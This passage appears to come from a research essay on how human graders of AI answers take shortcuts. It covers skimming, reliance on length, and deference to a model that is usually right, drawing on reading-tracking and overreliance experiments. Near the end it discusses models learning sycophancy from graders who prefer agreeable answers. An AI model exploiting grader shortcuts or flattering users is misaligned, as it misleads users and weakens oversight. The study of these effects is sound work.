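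The substitution prediction is that when a grader leaves out a feature that takes a lot of effort to judge, easier cues correlated with it will gain weight. In the example, if length is the only evidence, a length difference of one standard deviation should move the grader's estimate of the quality difference by 0.30 standard deviations. If the grader also knows the result of the fact check, the same length difference should move the estimate by only 0.11, and the grader may ignore length altogether. The prediction fails if length has the same weight whether or not graders can check facts. Passing this test is weaker support for the model than passing the others, because anyone who weighs evidence sensibly would rely more on length when the facts were unavailable, even if thinking took them no effort.

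The validity prediction is that graders weight a cue by how well it has tracked quality in their experience, so the cue misleads them when that correlation changes. Kahneman gave an example from vision in his 2002 Nobel lecture. Distant mountains look blurred, so people use blur to judge distance, and on hazy days they overestimate how far away mountains are. They know the day is hazy but usually don't correct for it.

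Graders could learn a cue's validity like the simulated learner in *Simple trees in complex forests* (2016). That learner starts with hunches about which cues are useful and whether each counts for or against an option, then revises them as it finds out which judgements were right. To test the prediction, a researcher could give one group of graders feedback on pairs where longer answers are usually better, and another group feedback on pairs where they are usually worse. If both groups then give length the same weight, the prediction is wrong. A failure to adjust without feedback would be only weak evidence against it, because many graders never find out whether they were right, and their idea of a good answer may come from school essays or search results.

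Finally, the model predicts that graders will give no weight to a cue unrelated to quality, because attending to it takes effort and adds no accuracy. The side of the screen on which an answer appears is a good test of this prediction if a computer assigns it at random. A consistent preference for one side would count against the model, but only among graders whose verdicts also respond to the content of the answers. Graders who don't read the answers will be right half the time whichever side they choose, so always choosing the left doesn't reduce their accuracy.

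### Rival theories

Other theories of limited attention make some of the same predictions, so evidence for the five would not show that graders use construals in particular. In rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed, a given amount of information costs the same whichever feature it comes from. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, also cover choices in which one option looks better than the other beforehand. For two answers a and b, their rule gives

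$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a)}{\Pr(b)} = \frac{(v_a - v_b) + (\alpha_a - \alpha_b)}{\lambda}$$

where v is the true value of an answer, α reflects how good it seemed before any examination, and λ is the cost per unit of information. As λ rises, choices depend less on v and more on the person's prior beliefs. Matějka and McKay interpret these beliefs as the immediately apparent characteristics of the options. For a grader, these could include length, so rational inattention also predicts that graders rely more on length when checking is harder.

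The theories make different predictions about two features that both take effort to judge, such as factual accuracy and sound reasoning. In the formula above, both affect the choice only through v. If accuracy counts twice as much as reasoning when there is plenty of time, it should still do so under a tight deadline, although both will count for less. A grader who simplifies by construal would tend to drop one and keep the other. The economist Xavier Gabaix points out that Sims's original approach weakens every dimension equally, and that later researchers have changed it to avoid this. A version with a separate penalty for attending to each feature would be hard to tell apart from construal.

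Gabaix's own theory, which Gabaix sets out in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014), does let people drop minor features. Ho and colleagues describe their cost for construals as a generalisation of such models. In its recommended form, the attention m that a person gives to a feature is

$$m_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\kappa}{\mu_i^2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where μ is how strongly the feature should affect the decision, σ is how much it usually varies, and κ is the cost of attention. If μ²σ² is 0.5, a person for whom κ is 0.1 gives the feature 80% of its proper weight, and a person for whom κ is 0.5 or more ignores it.

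Attention thus comes in degrees, whereas a grader in the construal model uses a feature fully or not at all. This difference is hard to observe in a group, because Gabaix proves that, in a basic version of the problem, a crowd of all-or-nothing people who differ in how much effort attention takes behaves on average like one partly attentive person. The weight on easy-to-check cues is a better test. In Gabaix's model, a person who ignores a feature replaces it with a default, as a shopper who doesn't read a price tag assumes the usual price. Attention never exceeds 1, so no cue can get more weight than it would from someone who considered everything. In the worked example, that limit is 0.11 for length, but in the construal model length's weight rises to 0.30 when the grader skips the facts. A weight well above the fully informed one would therefore favour the construal model.

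Take-the-best is a rule of thumb for choosing between two options, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. A person considers one cue at a time, starting with the most valid, and decides by the first cue that distinguishes the options. For example, someone judging which of two German cities is larger might consider whether each has a football team in the top league. When only one of the cities has a team, it is the larger one 87% of the time. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call this percentage the cue's validity. By the same measure, the length cue in the worked example has a validity of 59.7%. In a simulated contest using 83 German cities, take-the-best matched or beat methods that combined all the cues, including multiple regression, while looking up less information.

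Take-the-best may be a special case of resource rationality rather than a competitor. Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths (2017), in *An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice*, used a computer to search for the best strategies for choosing among gambles when each look at a payoff carried a penalty. For low-stakes choices in which one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search arrived at take-the-best every time. For high-stakes choices, the strategies it found never used that rule and involved inspecting most of the payoffs. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives the same rule as the best policy for someone who is unsure how precise the cues are.

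Graders who use more than one feature would show which description is better. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) explains that take-the-best uses only the direction of the difference on the deciding cue, not its size. Suppose one answer has slightly fewer errors and the other is far clearer and more complete. If accuracy is the most valid cue, a take-the-best grader picks the answer with fewer errors, however large the other differences are. A grader whose construal includes both accuracy and clarity can let a big advantage in clarity outweigh a small one in accuracy.

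The grader counts a difference in errors only if it is large enough. Peltola and Jokinen (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, extend the rule so that it learns how large a difference must be before a cue decides the choice. They also use it to interpret biased preferences from a simulated user helping to train a machine learning system. This is close to fitting a model of simplified judgement to a real grader.

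Attribute substitution is a more psychological explanation. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick propose that a person faced with a hard question often answers an easier, related one without noticing. Kahneman's lecture describes an experiment in which graduate students read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Their rankings correlated 0.97 with another group's rankings of how much Tom resembled a typical student in each field. Yet the students had information suggesting the sketch was unreliable, and the fields Tom resembled most tended to have few students.

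A grader who is asked which answer is more accurate might likewise report which one seems more expert. The construal model makes a similar prediction but explains it by the effort of checking and the validity of the cue. Attribute substitution instead depends on how readily the easier question comes to mind. Kahneman cites a survey that asked college students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. Their answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first.

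The same manipulation could distinguish the two theories in grading. A researcher could ask some graders which answer is longer before they give their verdict and ask the others afterwards, using only graders who don't check facts in either condition. The order doesn't change how valid length is as a cue or make facts easier to check. The construal model therefore predicts the same weight on length in both groups, while attribute substitution predicts more weight on length when the length question comes first.

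### Can the model fit anything?

The critics' complaint about freely chosen costs also applies to the grading model. If a grader skips the fact check, a theorist can always say that checking must have cost more than 0.21. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) describes the usual method of resource-rational analysis as iterative, with researchers revising a model to bring it closer to people's real limits. A critic could say that they simply add costs until the model fits.

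A cost of information that fits one result may not fit the next. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) shows for a broad class of models that a fixed cost of information restricts how a person can behave across different sets of options, and it develops a test of whether someone's choices are consistent with a given cost. In the worked example, if a grader starts checking facts when the stakes reach 1.5, the cost of checking must be about 0.31. On another set of pairs, in which length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the same grader should start checking only when the stakes reach about 2.2. If the grader checks at low stakes but not at high stakes, with everything else the same, no fixed cost can explain the behaviour.

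Lieder and colleagues set the cost of a look at three cents because that roughly reproduced the average number of looks in their experiment, so matching that average doesn't test the model. The differences between high and low stakes do test it, because a single cost had to account for both.

A better approach is to measure the cost separately. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 76 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and the researchers adapted a method from research on mental effort to put a money value on the AI's explanations. Participants valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the maze was harder. A researcher could price a fact check the same way, put that price into the formula and predict which graders will check.

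Even when researchers set the fee for each look, a model still has some freedom, because looking may take effort that the fee doesn't cover. Krueger and colleagues set such a fee, and people looked at 3.8 fewer payoffs on average than the best strategy would have and earned only 57% as many points. Krueger and colleagues estimated that uncovered effort, such as moving the mouse and taking in the numbers, could explain 23% of the shortfall in points. Poor choice of strategy explained 63%, mostly because people gambled at random when they should have looked at something first. The evidence that people respond to costs and stakes in the right direction is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they balance the two optimally.

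### Taste or simplification

A grader may also favour long or tidy answers simply because they are pleasant to read, without using length as a sign of anything else. Both this taste and the use of length as a cue produce a positive weight on length, so measuring the weight can't distinguish them. Easier fact-checking would correct only the use of length as a cue. The taste may not need correcting if the eventual users share it.

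The two explanations predict different results when checking gets easier. A researcher could give half the graders the relevant source text beside each claim and leave the others to find it themselves. If graders use length as a substitute for checking, length should have less weight in the group given the sources. If they simply like long answers, its weight should be the same in both groups.

The researcher would need to estimate the weight on length with a choice formula that includes the difference in accuracy as a separate term. Counting how often the longer answer wins could mislead, because even a grader whose taste for length hasn't changed will pick the longer answer less often once they start deciding some pairs on accuracy. Offering a bonus for correct verdicts would be a poorer test than making checks easier, because a grader who likes long answers might set that preference aside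 to earn the bonus.

The weight on length could also fall only partway. The remaining weight may reflect a taste for length, but length can also indicate qualities that a fact check misses, such as whether the answer covers everything the user asked. In the worked example, a grader with no taste for length who could see both cues without effort would still give length a weight of 0.11. To attribute the remaining weight to taste, a researcher would have to make those qualities easy to check too and find that length still had an effect.

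## What graders read and what they skip

A grader cannot mark an answer down for a false claim they never read. Grading therefore starts with the effort of reading, which researchers can observe by recording where people look or which words they uncover. Three recent datasets contain such recordings of people judging AI answers. None of the researchers varied the effort of reading or the reward for a correct verdict, so the recordings are better evidence of what graders skip than of why they skip it.

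### Unread endings

The largest of the three is PreferRead, which de Langis and colleagues collected from 300 online workers. Three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs of answers. The text stayed blurred until the worker moved the mouse over it. The software logged every word under the cursor, so it recorded the order in which workers read the prompt and the answers, and which words they skipped.

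Workers rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. On average they skipped 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. By a stricter measure, which counts a word as read only if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds, they read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. Even a careful reader would score well below 100% on this measure, because people spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the".

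*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar figure in a laboratory, using an eye tracker instead of a mouse. It recorded 24 people reading answers that averaged only 58 words. All the participants had at least a master's degree and could decline prompts they didn't know enough to judge, yet they never looked directly at about half of the words. In ordinary reading, though, people can recognise a short word beside the one they are looking at, so they probably read some of those words. The pattern in PreferRead is more informative than the overall percentage, because the skipping was concentrated near the end of an answer, while short words occur throughout.

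Graders also give most of their attention to the beginning of longer answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built the IFLLM dataset from 59 online workers, who asked chatbots their own questions on topics they had picked. The researchers used webcams to estimate where each worker was looking. Workers soon reached the end of short answers and went back over what they had read. They moved through long answers more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. Individuals differed a great deal, with some reading steadily to the end, some stopping partway and turning back, and some barely reading the answer.

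IFLLM probably understates how much graders skip, because Chang and colleagues screened the original 83 workers for how much of the text they had viewed and how well they summarised the conversation, and removed 24 of them.

PreferRead may overstate how much graders skip, because reading through a window moved with a mouse takes more effort than reading a page. Workers averaged between 315 and 338 milliseconds per word, which is about 180 to 190 words a minute, against roughly 240 for ordinary silent reading. In a pilot survey, 7 of the 20 people who commented on the mouse complained that it slowed them down. The technique lets people skip words and go back, which makes it more natural than some alternatives, as Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. But when people choose between apartments or gambles, uncovering information with a mouse makes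 them slower and more systematic than simply looking at it, and it changes some of their choices. If people skip more when reading takes more effort, as predicted, the same workers would have skipped less of an ordinary page. PreferRead may also understate skipping, because its answers were less than half as long as the ones NVIDIA's graders compared, and de Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of their source material.

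### Does attention drive the choice or follow it?

The grading model can explain why people leave a poor answer unfinished. In its worked example, a correct verdict was worth ten minutes of effort. Suppose a grader halfway through a 130-word answer has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and reading the rest would raise that to 93%. The extra three percentage points are worth 18 seconds of effort. A grader reading at an ordinary pace would need about 16 seconds for the remaining 65 words and should read on, but one reading at the pace of the PreferRead workers would need about 21 seconds and should stop.

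Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, used a related resource-rational model to calculate that people choosing between items should look at the ones that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. An answer that starts badly should therefore get less attention. This matches what the PreferRead workers did. They re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of comparisons and to the one they rejected in 25%. When they re-read anything, the chosen answer was the last thing they returned to 74% of the time.

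In this account, graders skip text because they have already decided. The grader sees that an answer is poor, settles on the other one and stops reading. But the recording would look the same if the skipping came first. A tired or hurried grader may read only part of an answer, miss what is good about it and reject it for that reason. Skipping the text then affects the verdict, whereas in the first case it may not have mattered.

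The reading data in IFLLM help predict verdicts. Models given only the text of the question and the two answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, and the further a worker had read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. The real improvement is probably smaller. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the comparisons, including those on which they then tested the model, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that selection, the model reached 61%. Some measurements also cover the time when workers were entering their verdicts, so some of the model's accuracy may come from people looking at an answer they have already chosen.

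In OASST-ETC, readers spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern above. The labels "rejected" and "preferred" came from the people who had graded the answers for an earlier dataset, not from the readers. The rejected answers may also have been slower to read, since a program that Lopez-Cardona and colleagues ran to predict reading times from the text alone produced a weaker version of the same difference. And a reader can spend longer on each word of an answer while reading fewer of its words.

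Psychologists have studied cause and effect between looking and choosing more thoroughly with snacks. In a common experiment, hungry people rate snacks and then choose between pairs of them while an eye tracker records their gaze. They usually choose the one they looked at last. One popular explanation is that people discount the value of whichever snack they are not looking at, so looking at a snack makes them more likely to choose it.

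*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) tests this explanation on several published datasets. If people discount the snack they aren't looking at by a fixed proportion, the last look should matter most when both snacks are favourites, because there is more value to discount. People should also spend an unusually long time looking at the snack they rated lower when they choose it. Neither prediction held, and the optimal model of Callaway and colleagues makes both of them too.

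The patterns fit better if people decide first and then look at their choice just before they press the key. Their gaze continued to move towards the chosen snack even after the key press, when looking could no longer affect the choice. This explanation is also incomplete, because a decision made at the end can't explain why people who looked longer at the first snack were somewhat more likely to choose it, even when they then looked at the other one.

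Experiments that control where people look show that attention itself has a small influence on choice. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled experiments on choices between two options. People chose the option shown for longer 54.1% of the time and the option they were made to look at last 53.2% of the time. Controlling which option they looked at first made no detectable difference.

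Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, measured the effect in points. They tracked people's eyes and timed the prompt to choose so that people were usually looking at a particular option. When that option was the gamble, people considered a 50% chance of 266 points as good as 100 points for certain. When it was the safe option, the gamble had to offer 283 points to seem as good.

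Both effects could be larger in grading. A longer look at a snack adds little information because a person can take it in at a glance, but an unread paragraph may contain an error that would reverse the grader's verdict. A grader can also decide long before reporting the decision. The gap between deciding and reporting is a fraction of a second in the snack experiments, while a grader who decides halfway through an answer may leave dozens of words unread.

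An experiment could separate the two directions by making some graders finish both answers. De Langis and colleagues suggest encouraging this by asking comprehension questions about the later parts. If graders skip text only after reaching a decision that the rest would not change, the extra reading should hardly alter their verdicts. If they are missing things that matter, graders who have to finish should vote less often than the others for an answer with an error in its last paragraph. Giving the same pairs to more graders, in plain text for some and blurred text for others, would also test the prediction that graders read less when reading takes more effort. Those with plain text should read further and catch more of the late errors.

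### Why agreement is not accuracy

Skimming did not make the PreferRead workers disagree. Workers who chose the same answer had read 58% of the words on average, and those who chose different answers had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the grades. But PreferRead has no independent measure of which answer was better, so this conclusion is based only on agreement between workers.

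Suppose that in one of every five pairs, an error near the end of an answer reverses which answer is better. Each grader has a 90% chance of picking the answer that looks better based on what they have read. The table shows what happens when two such graders judge the same pairs independently.

| Two graders | How often they agree | How often each is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both skip the endings | 82% | 74% |
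| Both read to the end | 82% | 90% |
| One skips, one reads | 69% | 74% and 90% |

The two graders who skip parts of the answers agree as often as the two who read everything, because they make the same mistake on the same pairs. Replacing one of the graders who skip with a careful reader makes the grades more accurate but lowers agreement. A developer who used agreement to identify unreliable graders could remove the careful one.

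Disagreement from other sources would also make a modest effect of skimming hard to detect in PreferRead. Agreement between workers was only 0.25 after correction for chance. If the two verdicts were equally common, that means two workers picked the same answer about 62% of the time.

Workers who agreed were also more likely to have re-read something. Those who disagreed read about 7% more slowly and were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. De Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. If so, workers were spending extra effort on close comparisons, where the UK AI Security Institute's advice would often be to spend less. But a comparison can feel close because the answers are equally good or because their difference is hard to find, and more reading would help only in the second case.

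The results on order are more encouraging, because workers showed no preference for either position when the software put answers on the left or right at random. With nearly 3,000 judgements, an overall bias of more than two or three percentage points would probably have been visible. The lack of preference supports the prediction that graders, at least on average, give no weight to a cue unrelated to quality, whereas many language models that grade answers do favour one position. Some workers could still have favoured the left and others the right. The layout can also affect reading without affecting the verdict, since IFLLM's workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one.

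### Many criteria and few impressions

Graders can also simplify an answer after reading it. Many grading forms require separate scores for qualities such as correctness, relevance and depth. A grader who has assessed only two or three features still has to fill in the remaining scores, and the easiest way is to base them on the same impressions.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Plausibility as Failure*, a small qualitative study. Three evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two analysts then compared the evaluators' scores with their written explanations and looked for recurring patterns. All five belonged to the research team, at a Portuguese university.

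In the first round, the analysts found that evaluators confused eleven of the form's criteria with other criteria. For instance, an explanation under "relevance" might be about depth, bias or consistency. Some explanations contradicted the scores beside them. In the second round, plain questions replaced the names of the criteria, but the confusion continued. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators had reduced the form to a handful of overall impressions, such as how complete, clear and natural an answer seemed.

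Evaluators' impressions depended partly on length and the number of references. Evaluators complained that correct answers were too brief but seldom objected to irrelevant material. When asked about the rights of bus passengers after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386. The analysts found that the extra length did not improve quality proportionately, and evaluators did not always criticise it. Evaluators also often treated a long list of references as a sign of credibility without checking whether the sources existed or were relevant.

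The last round used trick questions, including one about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, although they were academics who knew the study was about errors in AI answers.

These observations fit the substitution prediction, which is that cues that are easy to judge gain weight when graders leave out features that take more effort to judge. The support is weak, however, because Oliveira and colleagues did not measure the weight of each cue or compare evaluators who could check easily with evaluators who could not. They report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the prompts and the form also changed between rounds, which took place in separate months. Everyone involved described the workload as overwhelming,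 so the evaluators may have simplified more than graders with fewer questions to answer.

The form may explain some of the confusion. Criteria such as "agreement", "consistency" and "entailment" overlap in meaning, so graders could mix them up even after reading every word carefully. A clearer test would give graders the same answers and the same time but vary the number of criteria. If limited effort causes the confusion, correctness scores should closely match the facts when graders judge only correctness, and depend more on their overall impression as criteria are added.

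## Experiments on whether people check an AI's answer

A grader can read an entire answer without checking whether it is true. Vasconcelos and colleagues studied what makes people check by varying the effort of checking and the reward for being right. Participants solved mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and the researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a person accepts.

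### The maze studies

The five studies had 731 participants, who each earned $4 for about 20 minutes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and the AI suggested one. The researchers simulated the AI and made 80% of its suggestions correct, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. Someone choosing exits at random would accept a quarter of the wrong suggestions.

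In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the other half also saw a highlighted path to it from the start. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could spot the error by following the path instead of solving the maze. Within each half, 85 people did small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares) and 85 did large ones (50 by 50).

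The second study made the explanation harder to use by writing the path beside the maze as a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". The researchers compared a new group of 170 people who saw this list with the people who had seen the highlighted path. In the fourth study, 114 people did large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

Vasconcelos and colleagues show most of the overreliance rates in charts and report the differences as model coefficients, which appear to be log-odds. The table converts these coefficients to odds ratios. With an odds ratio of 0.2, a person who would have accepted half of the wrong suggestions would accept a sixth of them.

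| Change | Maze | People | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of small, no path | – | 85, who did both | 53 | 13 to 240 |
| Highlighted path added | Small | 85 and 85 | 0.85 | 0.11 to 5.4 |
| Highlighted path added | Medium | 85 and 85 | 0.40 | 0.12 to 1.4 |
| Highlighted path added | Large | 85 and 85 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
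| Highlighted path instead of written | Medium | 85 and 85 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Highlighted path instead of written | Large | 85 and 85 | 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.50 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Large | 114, who did both | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

The third study added 31 people to the earlier large-maze groups to find out how much overreliance could be reduced. For 16 of them, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall. For the other 15, the path turned blue after crossing the wall, and these 15 people accepted none of the wrong suggestions.

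These results support the prediction that people check less when checking takes more effort. The clearest evidence is the comparison between the highlighted and written paths, which give the same information about the same mazes and differ only in the effort needed to use it. The effect of maze size is harder to interpret. Someone who tries to check a large maze may get lost and fall back on the AI's suggestion, so overreliance can rise even if people try just as hard to check.

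The bonus doesn't have this problem, because changing it doesn't change the maze. The bonus result therefore supports the stakes prediction, although the amounts were small. Someone who always accepts the suggestion is right about 80% of the time, so checking can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. That increase is worth 0.2 cents per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one, which participants would earn in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds at the basic pay of $12 an hour. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes, so money was probably not their only reason for getting them right.

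The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. After practising with the AI, each of 76 people made five choices about how to do another maze. They could earn 100 credits doing it with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits, starting at 50, doing it with the path explaining the suggestion as well. The next offer for the path was lower if they took it and higher if they refused. The last offer estimates the point at which a person finds the two options equally attractive. Someone who ends at 70 credits is giving up 30 to avoid the extra effort of working without the path.

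On medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 credits more for the highlighted path than for the written one, or a little under 2 cents per maze (100 credits were worth 10 cents). They also gave up 17.0 credits more for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones. People therefore gave up more for the explanation that had reduced overreliance more.

### From mazes to written answers

Anyone can see whether a highlighted path crosses a wall, so checking it takes no special knowledge. Many explanations are less conclusive. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues tested feature-based explanations, which show what information influenced the AI's prediction. These explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, the reverse of the maze result. As the paper's title suggests, such an explanation helps people catch a mistake only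 if they already know enough to recognise one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a reading task. Participants answered questions about either one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and some saw the AI's answer highlighted in the text. The effects did not look large, and the researchers stopped early. In one of the five-paragraph groups, at least 17 of 57 people wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The four extra paragraphs had probably added little effort, so this was a weak test of the prediction that people check less when checking takes more effort.

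*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence on prose. When a model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether they were right or wrong. When it gave sources, people relied more on its right answers and less on its wrong ones. A source can make a claim quicker to check, as the highlighted path did in the maze, while an explanation can make a claim more convincing without making it easier to check. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, an error they could find without leaving the page.

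Money also affects how much people rely on AI in tasks other than mazes. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary stakes reduced people's reliance on AI advice and made their answers more accurate, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary. The stakes also made people more willing to say they didn't know, by about the same amount with or without AI advice. But AI advice made people's answers less accurate at both levels of stakes.

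Overreliance measures checking only indirectly, because a person can check an answer and still accept it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain a chatbot was, and recorded whether people opened its links or searched the web themselves. People did not check least in the version where they agreed with the AI most.

The maze results are therefore most relevant to features that a grader can verify quickly and conclusively, such as whether a linked page contains a quotation. They are a poorer guide to legal or medical claims that a grader could not judge even with the source open. Vasconcelos and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend to tasks with no single correct answer, which include much of what graders do.

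### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Checking is worth less when the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The study followed up an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. That result seemed to show that people could supervise a model that knew more than they did.

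Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation. People may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy needs little conversation, and on factual questions people sent fewer messages when they answered correctly (an average of 4.5, against 5.6 when wrong). The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment. The evidence is indirect, though, because hard questions could lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern did not appear on questions about a text that participants had to read.

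Suppose a grader knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-choice questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the grader knows the answer. If the grader uses their own answer when they know it and accepts the model's answer otherwise, they get 20% plus three quarters of the remaining 80%, which is 80% in total. The model alone would score 75%, and a grader who guessed on the questions they didn't know would score 60%. But a grader who accepts the model's answers on those questions catches none of its errors there. If a later model knows everything the grader knows, this strategy does no better than the model alone, and the grader catches none of the model's errors.

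For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants would be able to answer. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. An OpenAI chatbot had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the chatbot, still below the chatbot's 75%.

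Of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, participants answered 72 (38%) correctly. Their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must also have rejected about 18% of the chatbot's correct answers. In 40 of the 72 successes, about a fifth of the chatbot's errors, participants drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together. In another 20, the chatbot itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In the other 12, the participant learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently entered the wrong choice.

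These figures help show when it is rational to defer. Let p be the model's accuracy, d the share of its errors that a check corrects, and f the share of its right answers that a check wrongly overturns. With stakes s and effort c, as in the grading model, a check is worth making if

$$s\,[(1-p)\,d - p f] > c$$

In this experiment p was 0.75, d was about 0.38 and f was about 0.18, so the part in brackets is about −0.04. Participants would have been more accurate if they had always deferred to the chatbot, so questioning it would not have been worthwhile even if it had taken no effort.

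Checking is even less worthwhile when the model is better. If a correct verdict is worth ten minutes of effort, a perfect check is worth two and a half minutes when the model is right 75% of the time, but only 30 seconds when it is right 95% of the time. Graders who respond to this will check less as models improve, and a growing share of the errors they let through will look right to someone with their knowledge.

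Graders also have to estimate how accurate the model is, and their general opinion of AI may affect the estimate. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed AI-suggested labels. Their attitudes to AI influenced their responses, even though the labels were objectively right or wrong. The AI's accuracy at the start of the task did not seem to have a strong or lasting effect on the reviewers.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to make errors easier to find by having half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. These participants did not improve significantly more than the others overall, but they were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong. Half of the participants knew they might earn a £6 bonus, which had no detectable effect. This was a weak test of the stakes prediction, because the bonus depended on whether another AI could later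 improve its accuracy by imitating how the participant asked questions.

### When checking makes people surer of an error

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to judge GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions each, and gave them far more time, about 20 minutes of web research per question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. This half was right on 73% of the questions and the other half on 74%. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They scored 73% on average, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

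The scores of the freelancers who had no list were unusually close together, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten people without AI answers. A person who deferred to the AI on every question would score exactly 75%, so the freelancers' close clustering around 74% is consistent with widespread deference.

After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. The grading model doesn't predict this. It explains why people skip a check that takes effort, but the freelancers were paid to check and did so. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

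Long answers make this mistake easy because they contain many small claims. In one answer, GPT-4 translated a Lojban sentence phrase by phrase before choosing between two versions that differed by one word. A reader could confirm most of the translation without testing the word that mattered. Confirming such details should raise the reader's confidence only slightly. Suppose 90% of the details in right answers are true, compared with 80% in wrong ones. A reader who starts out 75% confident in the answer should then be only 83% confident after confirming four details.

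Recchia and colleagues offered the last 39 freelancers $15 for each correct answer, on top of the $17.50 that everyone earned per question. Those without the list were still right 74% of the time, and research still made people more confident in wrong answers. The instructions had also changed, so comparing this group with the earlier freelancers doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Few people chose to spend more than 20 minutes on a question. That may have been sensible, since improving accuracy by ten percentage points would have earned them an average of only $1.50 more per question, less than two minutes' pay.

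### Preferring answers that agree with the grader

The easiest way to check an answer is to compare it with what one already believes. A grader who knows the subject well enough to be right 90% of the time can choose between two contradictory answers this way with 90% accuracy. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, however, people's own beliefs were right only 60% of the time, even when they felt they were doing more than guessing. Where most graders share a misconception, those who rely on this check will tend to choose the wrong answer.

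When graders prefer answers that agree with them, models can learn sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already think. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises the early evidence. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in several commercial chatbots. They also analysed existing human grades and found that graders were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

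*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) later found no such preference among people. It compared pairs of answers that researchers had constructed to differ in a particular quality, because in ordinary grading data, answers that agree with the user may also be better in other ways. People chose the more sycophantic answer about 50% of the time, while language models acting as graders chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

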